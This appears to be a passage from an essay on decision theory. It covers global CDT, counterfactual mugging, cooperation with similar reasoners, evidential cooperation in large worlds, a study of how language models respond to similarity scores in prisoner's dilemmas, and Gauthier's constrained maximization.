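MacAskill objects to FDT much as two-boxers object to Gauthier and Greene. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to ask which rule would be best to have. He illustrates the difference with chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player who wants to win follows other rules, such as not bringing out the queen too early. He also thinks the best rules for a person to follow would be rough and simple, because nobody could constantly do the calculations that CDT, EDT or FDT requires.

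MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, applies CDT's standard separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else one might evaluate. Under global CDT, it can be rational to be someone who refuses blackmail and also rational to pay when a demand arrives. This is close to Parfit's rational irrationality, though MacAskill dislikes that phrase because the disposition to refuse is rational, the act of refusing is irrational, and no single thing is both.

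Some people sympathetic to FDT have considered a related compromise, which keeps nearly all of FDT's recommendations but treats them as claims about which commitments it would be good to have made. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should commit to refusing blackmail if she can do so before anyone decides whether to threaten her. She might therefore make one general commitment today to act in every future problem as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. She could use FDT and updateless decision theory to work out what this commitment covers, but decision theory would still determine which act is rational when the time comes.

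On this reading, nobody has to say that burning to death is the rational choice. But if the commitment has made the man in front of the boxes unable to take the right-hand box, he has no choice to assess. If he can still take it, he has to decide whether to keep the commitment, and MacAskill's argument applies as before. If he couldn't bear to betray his earlier self, he prefers burning to betrayal, and burning is then rational under CDT too, just as refusing the blackmailer is for the proud man.

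The compromise also gives no reason to pay in Nesov's problem unless the man made such a commitment before he heard about the coin. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) likewise holds that an agent who can commit in advance should commit to paying, but that an agent who is "born into" the problem should keep the $100. A comment on the same post suggests that anyone who makes himself updateless should do so with the probabilities he has at that moment. He would then pay if he later learned that a coin had landed tails, but he wouldn't have to pay if he already knew the result when he became updateless.

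### The authority of the earlier standpoint

Anyone who thinks the man should pay the predictor, without appealing to a commitment or unusual preferences, has to hold that he should still decide using the probabilities he had before he saw the evidence. That means giving heads a weight of one half even though he knows the coin landed tails. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this kind of loss. They say a follower of FDT takes the act that does best in her hypothetical comparison, even if it does badly in the world she observes.

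Nesov's problem requires even more. The man learned the rules and the result of the toss at the same time, so he never held the probabilities that favour paying. It is hard to see why he should defer to them, unless they are simply the right probabilities to use in judging anyone in his position.

Demski thinks this is the right standpoint mainly because a follower of FDT would keep her rule for later problems, whereas followers of CDT and EDT would often want to switch to FDT. Demski thinks the best rule should follow the best policy, which should prescribe the best acts. MacAskill can reply that this assumes the best rule always prescribes the best act, which his view, global CDT, denies.

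A symmetrical version of the mugging gives the defender of paying a better argument. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the man $10,000 if he would have paid had it landed the other way. A man who would pay in both cases is certain to end up with $9,900, while one who would refuse in both gets nothing. Nobody can dismiss the payer's advantage as an average that includes a result he knows didn't happen.

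A follower of CDT will still refuse to pay, because keeping his money leaves him $100 better off whatever he would have done on the other side. He defects against his twin for the same reason. But a follower of EDT may pay without judging the choice from an earlier standpoint. If he expects to reason the same way on both sides, paying is evidence that he would have paid on the other side, and so that he will get the $10,000. The symmetrical case is therefore a stronger argument against CDT than for deferring to the prior.

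In the original problem, the opponent can say that the heads case doesn't exist, and that the person deciding has no reason to choose as if he didn't know this. The defender will answer that people who pay do better on average. But this average includes the heads case, and they disagree about whether to include it, so the defender is assuming his own answer. The opponent does the same when he leaves it out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* concedes that nobody can refute someone who accepts as a basic principle that decisions should be best according to the prior.

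The defender can add that the man's policy already covered what he has learned. People usually abandon a plan because something happens that they hadn't considered, but the policy of paying was about tails from the start. This is a good point in Nesov's problem, where the loss is $100 and the man had an even chance of facing it. It applies just as well to Bomb, since the policy of taking the left box covered the one case in a trillion trillion. But in Bomb the man can avoid burning to death by paying $100, and most people will find it easier to believe that he should no longer act on the prior than that he should refuse to pay.

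## Cooperating with someone who reasons alike

A follower of EDT may pay in the symmetrical mugging because he expects to reason the same way whichever side the coin shows. He can have the same kind of reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a similar player, except that the other player is a real person making her own choice. Each player wants money only for herself, so cooperating is unlike the mother's gift to her daughter. If cooperating is rational, it must be because each player's choice is evidence about the other's.

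### Lewis's argument

Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between similar players is a Newcomb problem for each of them. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives an example whose payoffs make this easy to see. Alice and Sue are embezzling money from their employer. Each can authorise one payment, and because neither could pay herself, each has authorised $1,000,000 to the other. On the morning of the payments, the company changes its rules, and each woman can now replace her payment to the other with $1,000 to herself. They can't communicate, they will never meet again, and neither cares what happens to the other.

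| Newcomb's problem | Alice's situation |
|---|---|
| The thousand in the transparent box | The $1,000 she can pay herself |
| The million that may be in the opaque box | The $1,000,000 that Sue may send her |
| Taking one box | Leaving her payment to Sue unchanged |
| Taking both boxes | Paying herself instead |
| The prediction | Sue's choice |
| The predictor's accuracy | How reliably the two women choose alike |

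Lewis thought it made no difference that Sue isn't trying to predict anything and may choose after Alice does. Whether Alice gets her million depends on a process that someone could use to predict her choice, even if no one does. "The potentially predictive process par excellence is simulation", he wrote, in a passage that Neal quotes. To find out whether Lewis would take his thousand, one could put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch what it did. Sue is a replica of Alice, though perhaps not a very accurate one.

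Sue's choice doesn't need to match Alice's very reliably. Let R₁ be the probability that Sue cooperates given that Alice does, and R₂ the probability that Sue defects given that Alice does. For a follower of EDT, cooperating is worth R₁ × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth (1 − R₂) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating is better when R₁ + R₂ is more than 1.001, so their average must exceed 0.5005, which is also the threshold for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

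José Luis Bermúdez objects that, by definition, a player in a prisoner's dilemma has no knowledge of the other's choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice and the prediction are correlated. Neal calls this a dispute about words, because it doesn't tell Alice what to do. The tickle defence raises a more serious difficulty. If greed inclines both women to take the thousand, and Alice can already feel her own greed, then taking the money tells her nothing more about Sue. Ahmed replies that they may instead share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. Alice can't know how her deliberation will end until she has decided, so her decision still tells her something new about Sue.

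### The threshold in the ordinary game

Sue's million is so large compared with Alice's thousand that the slightest correlation is enough for EDT. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, requires much more. Suppose that, whichever choice a player makes, the other makes the same one with probability m. The expected payoffs are then:

- cooperate: 3 × m + 0 × (1 − m), which comes to 3m
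- defect: 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m), which comes to 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better when 7m is more than 5, so a follower of EDT cooperates once m exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

| Probability of matching choices | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

A follower of CDT doesn't use m. Defecting gets her 1 or 2 more than cooperating would, whatever the other player does, so she defects even when she is certain that they will choose alike, and so expects to get 1.

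### Superrationality

In *Scientific American* in 1983, Douglas Hofstadter proposed a different route to cooperation. He called players "superrational" if they are perfectly rational, assume that the others are superrational too, and conclude that they will all give the same answer to the same problem. Two good mathematicians who do the same sum will get the same result whether or not they know this in advance, but in a game, knowing that the players will choose alike can change the answer. Two superrational players can get only 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so they cooperate. They defect against someone who isn't superrational.

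Superrational players don't always do what looks most helpful, or even all do the same thing. In Hofstadter's "platonia dilemma", a trillionaire writes to 20 people and promises a billion dollars to anyone who sends him a telegram by noon the next day, provided nobody else does. By ordinary game theory, each should send one, since not sending one can't win anything, so nobody gets the money. Superrational players choose the method that works best if all 20 use it. Each rolls a 20-sided die and sends a telegram only if it shows a one, which gives them about a 38 percent chance that exactly one telegram arrives.

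Like Hofstadter, conventional game theorists expect identical players in a symmetrical game to end up with the same strategy. But they test that strategy by asking whether one player could do better if she alone changed hers. Hofstadter first assumes that the players will choose alike, then asks which shared choice is best.

A follower of CDT can accept that rational players choose alike and still conclude that both will defect. To conclude that she should cooperate, a player has to treat her choice as open while she deliberates, and evaluate each option as if the other player had chosen it too. A follower of EDT already reasons this way when she thinks her choice is evidence of the other's. Hofstadter adds a reason to expect the choices to match, but a follower of CDT still has no reason to take the match into account when she compares her options.

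His reason is also weak when applied to real people. Two philosophers picked at random from those who took a side on Newcomb's problem in the 2020 survey would agree only about 51 percent of the time, although both had presumably thought about it.

### Twins who cannot differ

In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the players are a deterministic computer program and its perfect copy, placed far apart and given exactly the same inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Unless a computer malfunctions, they will make the same choice.

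If the program writes a message on its whiteboard, the same words appear on its copy's whiteboard. Carlsmith imagines offering the program ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards differ. It can change its mind at the last moment or act on a whim, but the copy will do the same. He thinks that, for practical purposes, each controls what the other does, even if they are too far apart for light from one to reach the other before it chooses.

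Suppose the program follows CDT and starts out 99 percent sure that its copy will defect. It calculates that cooperating is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting is worth $11,000. Carlsmith calls defecting here "totally crazy". He objects that $10,000 is the wrong value for cooperating, because the program knows it will get $1,000,000 if it cooperates.

He finds this case more convincing than Newcomb's problem because it has no predictor who rewards irrationality. He thinks the argument for cooperating is just as strong after the copying as before. He is not claiming that cooperation is a good disposition to have or a good promise to have made in advance.

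A follower of CDT can reply that anyone who deliberates in a deterministic world has to imagine something impossible. If the program is going to defect, its code and inputs already rule out its cooperating, whatever the copy does. Both sides therefore imagine something impossible, but they disagree about what to hold fixed. This is a fair reply, but the program knows that the copies will match and doesn't yet know which choice it will make, so CDT has it set aside the one thing it is sure of. For someone who doesn't already accept CDT, this is probably its hardest recommendation to believe.

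The program might wonder which of the two copies it is, as the agent in Newcomb's problem might wonder whether she is a simulation, but this gives it no reason to refuse the $1,000. Whichever copy it is, taking the money makes that copy $1,000 richer, and it cares about nothing else. Neal doubts that such narrow selfishness makes sense. He argues that if a simulated person cared nothing for the real person she was copied from, then by the same logic she would have no reason to care about her own future self. If Carlsmith's twins cared equally about each other, CDT would have them cooperate, like Schwarz's clones, but this doesn't settle what selfish twins should do.

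### Beyond exact copies

Carlsmith thinks the argument survives small differences. If the copying introduced a few errors, or the twins wore different-colored hats, their choices would probably still be strongly correlated. However, he admits that the feeling of control fades quickly. Exact copies match even when they choose on a whim for toy money, whereas slightly different twins would soon diverge. He thinks a player should consider how well the twins' choices match when real money is at stake. A signal that the other twin has already chosen could weaken the match, because only one of them has seen it and some people defect once they think the matter is settled.

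FDT also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but its defenders have no precise account of when two different procedures are similar enough.

Neal defends defection between players who are merely similar. He agrees with Ahmed that EDT and CDT conflict here, and he thinks CDT is right. His first point against Lewis is that Sue's choice isn't a prediction about Alice in particular. If Mary, another embezzler of the same type, were in Alice's place, Sue's choice would be equally strong evidence about Mary. He therefore compares the prisoner's dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem.

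In this version, the predictor studies a sample of a population and estimates what share of the population would take one box. The participants know that the share is either 80 percent or 20 percent, but not which. If most people would take one box, the predictor puts $1 million in everyone's opaque box; otherwise she leaves them all empty. A participant who regards herself as typical will treat her own choice as evidence of what most people would do. For a follower of EDT, one-boxing is then worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

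| Population | One-boxers get | Two-boxers get |
|---|---|---|
| 80% would take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 20% would take one box | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers in both populations, though each two-boxer expects an empty box and each one-boxer expects a full one. Neal concludes that nobody can use the "why ain'cha rich?" argument here. Similarly, if embezzlers from one population meet at random, those who defect do $1,000 better on average than those who cooperate.

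An evidentialist can answer by pooling the two populations. If they are equally common, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers come from the population with full boxes. This is consistent with her refusal to pool the people who heard different messages before betting on the Yankees, because the bettor knew which message she had heard, while the participant doesn't know which population she belongs to.

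Neal also has an argument that doesn't depend on averages. Something must explain why Alice and Sue tend to choose alike, perhaps their education or the books they have read. If Alice knew all the details, she would learn nothing more about Sue from her own choice, and she would defect whatever the details were. Neal thinks she should therefore defect without knowing them. He suspects that people resist this conclusion because the possible causes are too numerous to picture, which encourages what the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking". Ahmed rejects this form of argument for Newcomb's problem. He thinks the agent faces a different problem once she learns the causes, because her act is then no longer a symptom of what is in the box, and the two problems may have different answers.

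Even EDT may not recommend cooperating with someone who reasons alike. Suppose Alice thinks of herself and Sue as two members of a population and doesn't know how many members cooperate. Neal treats her knowledge as equivalent to having watched 2a people in this situation, half of whom cooperated. If she then cooperates, her probability that Sue will cooperate rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2), and if she defects, it falls by the same amount. With a million and a thousand at stake, EDT recommends cooperating unless her knowledge is equivalent to about 1,000 observations or more.

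With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, knowledge worth just two observations is enough to make defecting better. Then a is 1, the probability of matching is 2/3, and the expected payoff is 2 for cooperating and 2.33 for defecting. So a follower of EDT should defect against a stranger in this game unless she has a more specific reason to think that they reason alike. If she knows exactly what share of the population cooperates, and knows nothing else that links her to the stranger, her own choice is no evidence of what the stranger will do.

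Reasoning from correlation can also lead to choices that look nothing like cooperation. Neal imagines a selfish voter who is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people towards the liberal candidate, whom she supports, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks that whether she votes is evidence of whether other conscientious people will vote, but not of what anyone else will do. Her voting would therefore be bad news for her own candidate, so under EDT she should stay at home even if voting is no trouble. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. A follower of EDT who cooperates with strangers for the same kind of reason can accept it, but can't dismiss it as superstition.

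### Evolution and the meeting of like with like

Neal allows that cooperators can do better on average if embezzlers come from several groups and each meets someone from her own group. A cooperator is more likely to come from a group with many cooperators, and so is more likely to meet another cooperator. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed how much this matters in evolution. When individuals tend to meet others of their own type, selection favours a type according to the average payoff its members get from the encounters they actually have. This average has the same form as EDT's formula, with the frequencies of encounters in place of an agent's probabilities.

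The effect is easy to calculate for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each player meets her own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a share x are cooperators. The average payoffs are:

- cooperators: 3 × (r + (1 − r)x)
- defectors: 1 + 4 × (1 − r)x

Cooperators are ahead by 3r − 1 − (1 − r)x. If the types meet at random, r is 0 and this is negative whatever x is, so defectors take over. If r is more than 1/3, a few cooperators can spread among defectors. If r is more than 1/2, they spread until no defectors are left. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles into a mixture. For example, when r is 0.4, a third of the population are cooperators.

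None of this shows that a person in such a population should cooperate. The averages compare cooperators with defectors, and the two groups meet different partners. If any one cooperator had defected instead, she would have had the same partner and scored 1 or 2 more. She may belong to a successful type because her parents cooperated and her neighbours are mostly relatives, but she can't change either by what she does now. The calculation also applies to bacteria, which don't make choices.

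EDT's formula predicts which type will spread, as an evidentialist might point out, but that prediction uses frequencies in the whole population, whereas an agent who follows EDT uses what she knows. If she already knows that she is the cooperative type and that people mostly meet their own type, she can expect a cooperative partner before she decides. She may still expect one if she defects this time. In that case EDT agrees with CDT that she should defect, even though cooperators are spreading. Skyrms's result helps to explain why cooperative creatures exist, much as Parfit could explain why people who often meet robbers carry his drug.

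### Cooperating with agents out of reach

In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld extended the argument to agents so far away that neither they nor we can affect the other. His proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose we mainly want the universe to contain happy lives, and a distant civilisation mainly wants it to contain great music. We could make more music by giving up a little happiness, and they could create more happy lives by giving up a little music. If we both did so, we would both get more of what we want, although neither would ever find out about the other.

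The proposal needs several premises:

- The universe, or a larger collection of universes, is big enough to contain very many other agents.
- Some of them reason so much like us that our choosing to cooperate is evidence that they do too.
- A rational agent should count this evidence in favour of an act, even though the act has no effect on the other agents.
- These agents care about what happens in places they can't reach, and both sides can help each other at a reasonable cost.

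Unlike in some other proposals for trade without contact, nobody has to simulate anyone else or offer to return a favour. Correlation between the agents' choices is supposed to be enough for cooperation. This can make it hard to know whom to help. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Defenders of the proposal think Alice should help Charlie rather than Bob. If she helps Charlie because his choice is evidence about hers, this suggests that Bob will help Alice for the same reason.

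Followers of CDT reject the third premise, for the same reason they defect against a twin. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that someone unsure which theory is right should often follow EDT anyway, because far more is at stake if the choices of many similar agents count. Defenders of Oesterheld's proposal don't want to rely on this argument alone. They agree that someone almost certain of CDT could reasonably refuse to act on such a small probability of such a large benefit.

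Another worry is that our choice can be only very weak evidence about any particular civilisation. Oesterheld answers that weak evidence about a great many agents can add up. If a box contains a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Likewise, if our choice slightly raises the probability that each of many agents cooperates, we can expect more of them to cooperate. This works only if the chances are largely independent. If our choice is probably evidence about none of these agents but has a tiny chance of being evidence about all of them, the argument again depends on a small probability of an enormous benefit.

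It is also unclear what cooperating would involve. A prisoner's dilemma has two acts, and everyone knows which is cooperative. Distant civilisations have different options and probably different ideas of what counts as doing nothing. Defenders suggest a general commitment to promote the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, since agents in very different situations could all make it. They concede that these difficulties reduce the proposal's expected value, and some critics think the difficulties make it irrelevant in practice.

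Knowledge can weaken the correlation too. A very advanced civilisation might already know what we are going to do, and then our choice can't be linked to its choice in the same way. Learning more ourselves could have a similar effect. Alice's decision was evidence about Sue's only because Alice didn't know how many people like them cooperate. A civilisation that knew how many of its distant counterparts cooperate would learn little from its own decision. Some defenders therefore think it may be better to commit early, which brings back the question of why an agent should choose with less information.

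Critics also say that if we have unseen links to strange agents everywhere, those links could do harm as easily as good. Defenders reply that the links would exist whether or not we tried to cooperate. An infinite universe would raise another problem, because a gain of one dollar for each of infinitely many copies adds up to the same infinite sum as a gain of two dollars each. Defenders say this is a problem for everyone's ethics, and mention several ways of ranking infinite outcomes that would solve it here.

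Oesterheld has estimated in conversation that if agents in his position acted on the proposal, he would value the result as much as multiplying the resources of those who share his values by 1.5 to 5. Nobody has published a detailed calculation supporting such a figure. Someone could cooperate with an exact copy in the next room and still doubt nearly every premise of the proposal, because she would have to guess everything about a distant civilisation that she knows about the copy.

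### Telling language models how similar they are

Language models are much closer to Carlsmith's twins than people are, since two agents may run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate more when they learn that the other player resembles them. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The researchers told nine models to maximise their own points and gave them a similarity score, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, for how similarly the two players reasoned and reached conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told the models that both players could see this score and that each was independently trying to maximise its own points. They collected ten answers for each setting.

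When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the score, the results differed greatly between models:

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | Always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
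| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80%, in 70% of cases, and not at all above that |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The threshold for cooperation depends on how "similar" is interpreted. Most often, the models treated X as the chance that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50 percent. A few answers assumed that a player who didn't copy the choice would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. When Kundu and colleagues made each player's cooperation worth 3 more points to the other, the threshold under the most common interpretation fell to 20 percent, and several models began to cooperate at much lower values of X. With more computation for reasoning, Gemini switched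 sharply at about 50 percent.

The models' written reasoning suggests they weren't cooperating out of concern for the other player. A separate model that classified the reasoning found appeals to individual gain in every setting, but hardly any to the players' combined payoff. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. When told that the other player was 100 percent similar, GPT-5.4 mini replied as a follower of CDT would to Hofstadter, reasoning that both players would see that defection was dominant and both would defect.

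A high score can also produce cooperation without being good evidence of anything. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another version, the researchers said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. EDT gives no reason to respond to such a score, so these models weren't consistently applying it. Cooperation also depended on wording. When the researchers described how different the players were instead of how similar, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero.

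Kundu and colleagues say that their experiments are unlikely to settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason in this way, since a follower of CDT would defect whatever the score. The experiments record how the models respond to a score, which in this part of the study didn't measure anything. Even if every model had cooperated at 100 percent, this could reflect arguments common in their training data, and it would be no better evidence for EDT than the survey of philosophers is for two-boxing.

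The researchers also computed real similarity scores for five of the models and had them play each other. The models averaged 1.73 points when the scores were based on how often they agreed about moral dilemmas, close to the 2 points for full cooperation. They averaged 1.02 when the scores were based on very difficult exam questions, where their answers differed widely. When the models instead judged their similarity themselves from each other's exam answers and explanations, they overestimated it, which raised the average to 1.62. A follower of CDT would add that any model that cooperated would have scored exactly one point more by defecting, whatever the other model did.

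## Cooperating on condition that the other will

A player in a prisoner's dilemma may be able to judge whether the other player is likely to cooperate, even if she has no reason to think that he reasons as she does. Gauthier built his theory of cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* on this ability. He compares two kinds of player, who both care only about their own payoffs but differ in disposition. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for herself at the time, so she defects. A constrained maximizer keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with anyone she judges likely to keep it too, and defects against everyone else, just as a straightforward maximizer would.

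### When the disposition pays

Suppose people meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Three numbers determine how each disposition does:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and both cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for her own kind, and cooperates while he defects.
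- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

In every other encounter both players defect and get 1. A constrained maximizer gains 2 when she and another recognise each other, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer takes her in. He gains 4 when he does so. The average payoffs are therefore:

- constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximizer is ahead when 2rp is more than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives the condition

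p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as others deceive them. If only a tenth are, the ratio must exceed 6.5. Even where nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, it must exceed 2. The table shows the averages when p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 3.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio needed | Constrained | Straightforward |
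|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| One third | 3 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.72 |

In Skyrms's model, cooperators prosper because they tend to meet one another. Here people meet at random, but cooperators still prosper because they can recognize one another and withhold cooperation from everyone else.

Both p and q depend on how well people can read each other. Gauthier took people to be "translucent", meaning that others can detect their intentions, though imperfectly. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use translucency to explain cooperation differently. In their account, a player who thinks of switching to defection worries that the other player will sense his guilt. Suppose he expects her to defect if she notices the switch and to cooperate otherwise. If she notices with probability d, defecting is worth 5 − 4d to him and cooperating is worth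 3, so he should cooperate when d is more than one half. A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning, because his defection would cause hers. But it works only if she can still change her choice after sensing his guilt.

Celeste Friend objected in 2001 that people often become easier to read as they come to trust each other. Translucency may then result from cooperation, in which case Gauthier can't use it to explain how cooperation starts.

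The calculation also leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer recognises another who fails to recognise her, so she cooperates and he defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this case and examines what values p and q can take. With the payoffs above, such cases raise the average for constrained maximizers, because payoffs of 5 and 0 add up to more than two payoffs of 1.

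Franssen's main objection is more serious. He thinks the argument may apply only to one person entering a population of people who follow simple rules instead of choosing rationally. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they all choose. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, a person does better as a constrained maximizer if more than a third of the others are constrained maximizers, and as a straightforward one if fewer are. A population entirely of either kind would therefore be stable, and the calculation doesn't show how people could get from the worse one to the better one.

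### Convincing pretenders

Parfit objected that it would be even better to appear trustworthy while remaining a straightforward maximizer. When half the population are constrained maximizers, they average 1.5 in the table. A straightforward maximizer who deceives them with probability f averages 1 + 2f, so he does better than they do if f is above 25 percent, which is only slightly above the typical 20 percent. Whether it is better to become a constrained maximizer therefore varies from person to person, and someone who is slightly better at deception than most should not become one.

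Gauthier first answered that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence. He later gave up this claim and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the losses from keeping promises that one could have got away with breaking. Parfit asks what those benefits could be for someone whom others would believe anyway. Peace of mind might be one, but he doubts that it is enough.

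Parfit also finds a problem with Gauthier's definition of a rational disposition. Gauthier calls a disposition rational if no other humanly possible disposition would make the person's life go better. Some people can deceive others reliably, so their disposition is humanly possible, and it would make a person's life go better than trustworthiness would. By this definition, trustworthiness would be irrational even for people who blush whenever they lie.

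In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier considers only situations in which a person can expect sincerity to serve her better than deception, and he supposes these are common. The restriction is reasonable, but it means his argument gives a good liar no reason to keep her word.

### From the disposition to the act

The formula for p/q shows only when the disposition is worth acquiring. As MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier also needs the claim, which Parfit rejects, that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

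Gauthier defends this step with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better harvesting together than alone. One farmer's crops will ripen next week, and the other's a week later. The second farmer will help next week only if he expects help in return. But the first is selling her farm after the harvest and moving to Florida, and she doesn't care what happens to him. Once he has helped her, helping him in return would only make her worse off. Both know this, so if she always does what is best for her from then on, he won't help, and each will harvest alone.

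She would like to give him a sincere assurance, because she is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so an insincere one won't work. Her life would go best if she assured him sincerely, received his help and then didn't help him with his crops. Gauthier points out that she can do each of these things but can't choose the whole sequence, because someone who plans to break an assurance isn't giving it sincerely. Of the courses she can choose, giving the assurance and keeping it is the best. Gauthier thinks this gives her a reason to help her neighbour when the time comes.

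One reply is that she has done as well as a rational person could, and that only people with other qualities, such as a talent for deceit, could do better. Gauthier answers that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that being a poor liar does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her according to her reasons. If choosing well by those reasons predictably makes her life go worse, he suspects she has misunderstood what her reasons are.

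A more determined critic says that the agent should convince herself that returning the help is rational, even though it isn't. Gauthier thinks this sounds plausible because people assume that acting is like believing. A belief can be useful but false, because its truth doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at it. The critic assumes that acts also have an independent standard, namely whether they make the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier denies that acts have such a standard. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

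This is a better argument than the one Parfit attacked, because it doesn't infer that a belief is true from the benefits of holding it. But it still needs some limit on which benefits count. Otherwise, if an eccentric paid people well to take whichever option came first in the alphabet, choosing alphabetically would become the rational way to deliberate, and each silly choice would be rational too. Gauthier could exclude such payments with a fairness condition like Greene's. The farmer's benefits would still count, because her neighbour responds to what she would do and not to how she reasons. Even then, his critic can accept that her way of deliberating is the best one to have but deny that this settles whether she should spend a day in her neighbour's field. Gauthier's view is a consistent alternative to the critic's, and his main reason for preferring it is that it doesn't make rationality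 a handicap.

### Threats as well as promises

If an act were rational because it came from a disposition that benefits the agent, it could also be rational to carry out a threat that had failed to deter. Lewis discusses this problem in *Devil's bargains and the real world*.

Suppose that a country gains 100 if its threat succeeds and loses 5,000 if it carries the threat out, and that the threat works 99 percent of the time. Becoming disposed to carry it out has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 49, so the country can expect to gain from the disposition. If the threat fails, then on Gauthier's earlier view, the country must carry it out and lose 5,000 for nothing. This has the same structure as Parfit's island case, where the man refuses a coconut and dies.

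Gauthier came to think that this view ignored what the agent has learned. When a threat fails, she learns that making it was a mistake, but she learns no such thing when her neighbour helps with the harvest, because her assurance has had the effect she wanted. On his revised test, she should therefore carry out a commitment only as long as doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it.

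He illustrates the difference with a lane the two farmers share. The neighbour proposes to stop helping to maintain it, because he knows she would rather maintain it alone than see it go to ruin. She could threaten to let it go to ruin. If the threat works, she never has to carry it out. If it fails, carrying it out leaves her with no usable lane, which is worse than maintaining it alone, as she would have done if she had made no threat. Under the revised test she shouldn't carry it out. Since she knows this in advance, she can't make the threat sincerely, and her neighbour stops helping.

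Gauthier defends drinking Kavka's toxin by asking his critics to imagine that the only way to win the million is to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would think this well worth it. He argues that simply deciding to drink must then also be rational, because it wins the same money without the miserable night. His critics can agree that deciding would be better than the couch but reply that only the couch removes the choice in the morning.

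Assurances can fail the test too. In one of Gauthier's examples, a woman will gain from an exchange of help only if she is lucky. She gets 5 if nobody helps. If she receives help and returns it, she gets 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4, which is more than 5. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word would leave her with 0 instead of 5, so she should then break it. The most she can promise is to return the help if she is lucky. Her partner gets 9 if he doesn't help her, 10 if he helps and she returns it, and 0 if he helps and she doesn't. Her conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to him, so he refuses, and they both miss an exchange that would have benefited them on average.

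To recover such agreements, Gauthier allows an agent to commit herself to a whole policy. A firm should retaliate against a rival that cuts its prices, even at a loss, if it is still better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliation. He makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would do the agent more harm if carried out than the whole policy could ever have done her good. So the revised theory permits carrying out some failed threats after all. Which ones it permits depends on how much the agent includes in one policy. The farmer who threatens once about the lane must back down, while a farmer who makes such threats all her life may have to let the lane go to ruin.

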